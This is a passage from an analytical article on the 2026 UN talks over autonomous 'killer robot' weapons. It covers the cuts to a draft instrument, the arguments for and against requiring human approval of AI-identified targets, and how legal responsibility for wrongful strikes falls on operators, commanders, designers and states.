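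The final text still says that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, and it restricts weapons that cannot operate within the law of war. But the two delegations removed a provision that would have required people to review targets identified by AI before an attack, and the requirement that weapons behave in a "predictable" and "reliable" way. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, adds that the text no longer mentions the design and development of weapons, or keeping a system's decisions explainable and traceable.

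These cuts left the principle of human control in place but removed much of the guidance on how an army should apply it. The deleted review came close to requiring a human in the loop for every target that AI identifies. References to design also matter, because engineers decide long before a battle whether a munition has an abort function and what an operator can see on screen. Without traceability, investigators may be unable to tell whether an operator overlooked a warning or never received one.

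At least one deletion can be defended, because a duty to review every target, read literally, would also bind interceptor crews during a mass attack. The drafters could have addressed this with an exemption, as the American directive does. The talks were private, so outsiders don't know whether anyone proposed one. The Post's account relies on documents and three people familiar with the discussions, so the list of cuts is better established than the reasons for them.

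### The November decision

The parties to the convention met again in Geneva from November 16 to decide what to do with the text. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session. After overnight talks, the parties agreed early on November 21 to spend two more years on an instrument. Anews reports that the expert group will develop it and recommend whether to make it a binding protocol. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate uses a weaker verb than "negotiate" because some delegations had objected to that word.

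This is modest progress since the previous review conference in 2021, which agreed only to consider proposals and elaborate "possible measures", according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). States have now committed to producing a document, but it could be voluntary guidance.

The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 states wanted a treaty quickly. In October, 163 states had backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. According to RBC-Ukraine, Ukraine and China were among those that supported or were open to a new protocol, although both are developing military AI.

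The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. Washington proposed voluntary guidelines that would take five years to draft, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Diplomats told The Guardian that the Americans were at least seeking consensus, while the Russians stalled. Some delegates argued that existing law was enough. In secondhand reports, RBC-Ukraine lists France and Germany among the opponents of a binding treaty, while IBTimes UK, citing NPR, lists them among the supporters.

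The Red Cross wants a treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict, as well as those that target people directly. States would restrict other autonomous weapons, for instance by limiting where and how long they may operate. Such a treaty would ban autonomous drones that target soldiers but could still allow interceptors that attack only drones. One reason to prohibit targeting people is that software may not detect that a soldier it has already selected has surrendered.

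The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a treaty. Supporters could negotiate one elsewhere, as states did when they banned antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions. That would be faster, but the treaty would bind only the states that join, and the countries whose drones cause the most concern would probably stay out.

### If the machine is more accurate

Supporters of autonomy ask why a person should approve strikes at all if software becomes better than people at identifying targets. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the 2000s that a machine could behave better than a soldier in some situations, because it feels no fear or anger and doesn't need to shoot first to protect itself. The Vincennes and Kabul cases, in which people misread what their equipment showed them, partly support this argument.

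But the software's greater accuracy alone doesn't justify removing human approval. An operator who can only approve or reject the software's targets can't add a wrong one, so an army that required both to agree would carry out no more wrongful strikes than if it relied on the software alone. The case for removing approval therefore has to rest on the drawbacks of requiring it.

Suppose the software proposes 1,000 targets and 10 are wrong. The deferential reviewer described earlier would stop 2 wrongful strikes and reject about 20 sound targets. Review would probably lead to more deaths than it prevents if those 20 are drones heading for an apartment block, but it would do little harm if they are trucks that another drone can examine in ten minutes. The argument against review is therefore strongest for urgent defense. It assumes that the software's designers and commanders would be equally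 careful with or without a reviewer, but some may accept worse software because they expect a person to catch its errors.

Nobody has shown that any system is that accurate in combat, and even a good average can hide a dangerous pattern of errors. Drones with the same software may all make the same mistake, such as taking ambulances for military trucks after snow has covered their markings, whereas tired soldiers make different ones. The Red Cross contrasts autonomous weapons with a bullet, whose path is predictable. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will hit, or when and where. Without knowing that, a commander can't easily make the estimate of civilian harm that the law requires.

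Another reply is that if a machine chooses whom to kill, nobody can fairly be blamed for its war crimes. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued this in 2007 and concluded that using such machines is wrong. But people do sometimes accept deaths for which nobody is to blame, as in a true accident, and the commander who launched the weapon may well deserve blame. Keeping a person in the loop doesn't guarantee that blame is assigned fairly either. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automation, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. Accountability is therefore a good reason to give operators real control rather than just have them sign off on strikes.

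Objections based on dignity would remain even if the software never made a mistake. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that a machine can't appreciate what it means to take a life. In November 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called letting autonomous weapons kill "crossing a moral red line". A skeptic can reply that landmines also lack this understanding, and that a civilian would presumably rather live under accurate software than die through a soldier's error. A human approval that takes 20 seconds also seems to show little respect for life. Dignity is still a plausible reason to treat weapons that target people differently from those that intercept missiles, which is one of the distinctions the Red Cross makes.

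### Who answers for a missed error

The operator is the easiest person to identify, since the log usually shows who approved the strike, but convicting the operator of a war crime is much harder. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilians. An honest mistake of fact is a defense if it means that the person lacked the required intent, as when an operator sincerely believes that a family's truck is a rocket launcher.

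Automation bias makes such mistakes more common and more likely to be honest. Some courts have accepted recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia did so in its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, but later rulings at the International Criminal Court have required more. Even recklessness would be hard to prove against a biased operator, because someone who trusts the label may never become aware of the risk. An operator who noticed something odd and approved the strike anyway faces more legal risk than one who hardly looked, unless a prosecutor can show that the second operator deliberately avoided looking.

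Military and national courts can also punish negligence, which depends on what a reasonable operator would have done. Bias helps the defense here too, because a lawyer can argue that if people usually follow a machine's wrong advice, as Skitka's students did, a reasonable person might have done the same. The prosecution can reply that those students had accurate gauges and should have checked them. A supervisor with only a veto may be even harder to prosecute, because they only failed to act.

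In 2015, an American gunship crew mistook a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a building held by the Taliban and killed 42 people. Targeting software did not cause the mistake, but the case shows how much legal responsibility depends on intent. The military disciplined 16 of its members but charged none with a crime, and its investigators said the attack was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital.

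Commanders often have more influence over missed errors than operators do. They decide how many targets a reviewer gets and whether anyone checks the intelligence. Under the Rome Statute, a commander is responsible for subordinates' crimes that the commander should have known about and failed to prevent. But this rule applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. An operator who made an honest mistake may not have committed one, and a drone can't commit a crime on its own. Without a subordinate's crime, a prosecutor would have to show that the commander intended the harm or, in courts with a lower standard, knew of the risk.

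If a test with planted errors shows that crews miss 40 percent of wrong targets, a commander who has read the result can't plausibly claim to have trusted their review. Commanders therefore have a selfish reason not to run such tests, so governments would need to make them compulsory.

Designers are further from the strike, and they can usually say they didn't choose the target. Military suppliers also have much more protection from civil claims than a carmaker like Tesla, which a Florida jury held partly responsible for a crash in which the driver was also at fault. American courts generally shield a contractor that built what the government approved and warned the government of known dangers. In 1992 an appeals court dismissed a suit by relatives of passengers on Iran Air Flight 655 against both the U.S. government and the companies that made Aegis, because American law bars claims that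 arise from combat.

As a result, blame can fall on the last person who touched the controls, as it did in Tempe, where prosecutors charged the safety driver and not Uber. After a military strike, it may fall on no one. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had followed the rules of engagement, and the people who left the misclassification problem out of the crew's training had done so years earlier.

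A state is responsible for what its armed forces do. It can break the law without any single person intending to, for example by failing to take feasible precautions. It then owes compensation, but making it pay is difficult. Most international courts can hear a case only if the state has consented, and governments often prefer to pay without admitting liability. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the people killed on Flight 655, without accepting legal liability. The Pentagon has not yet given the families of the children killed in Minab even an account of who approved the target.
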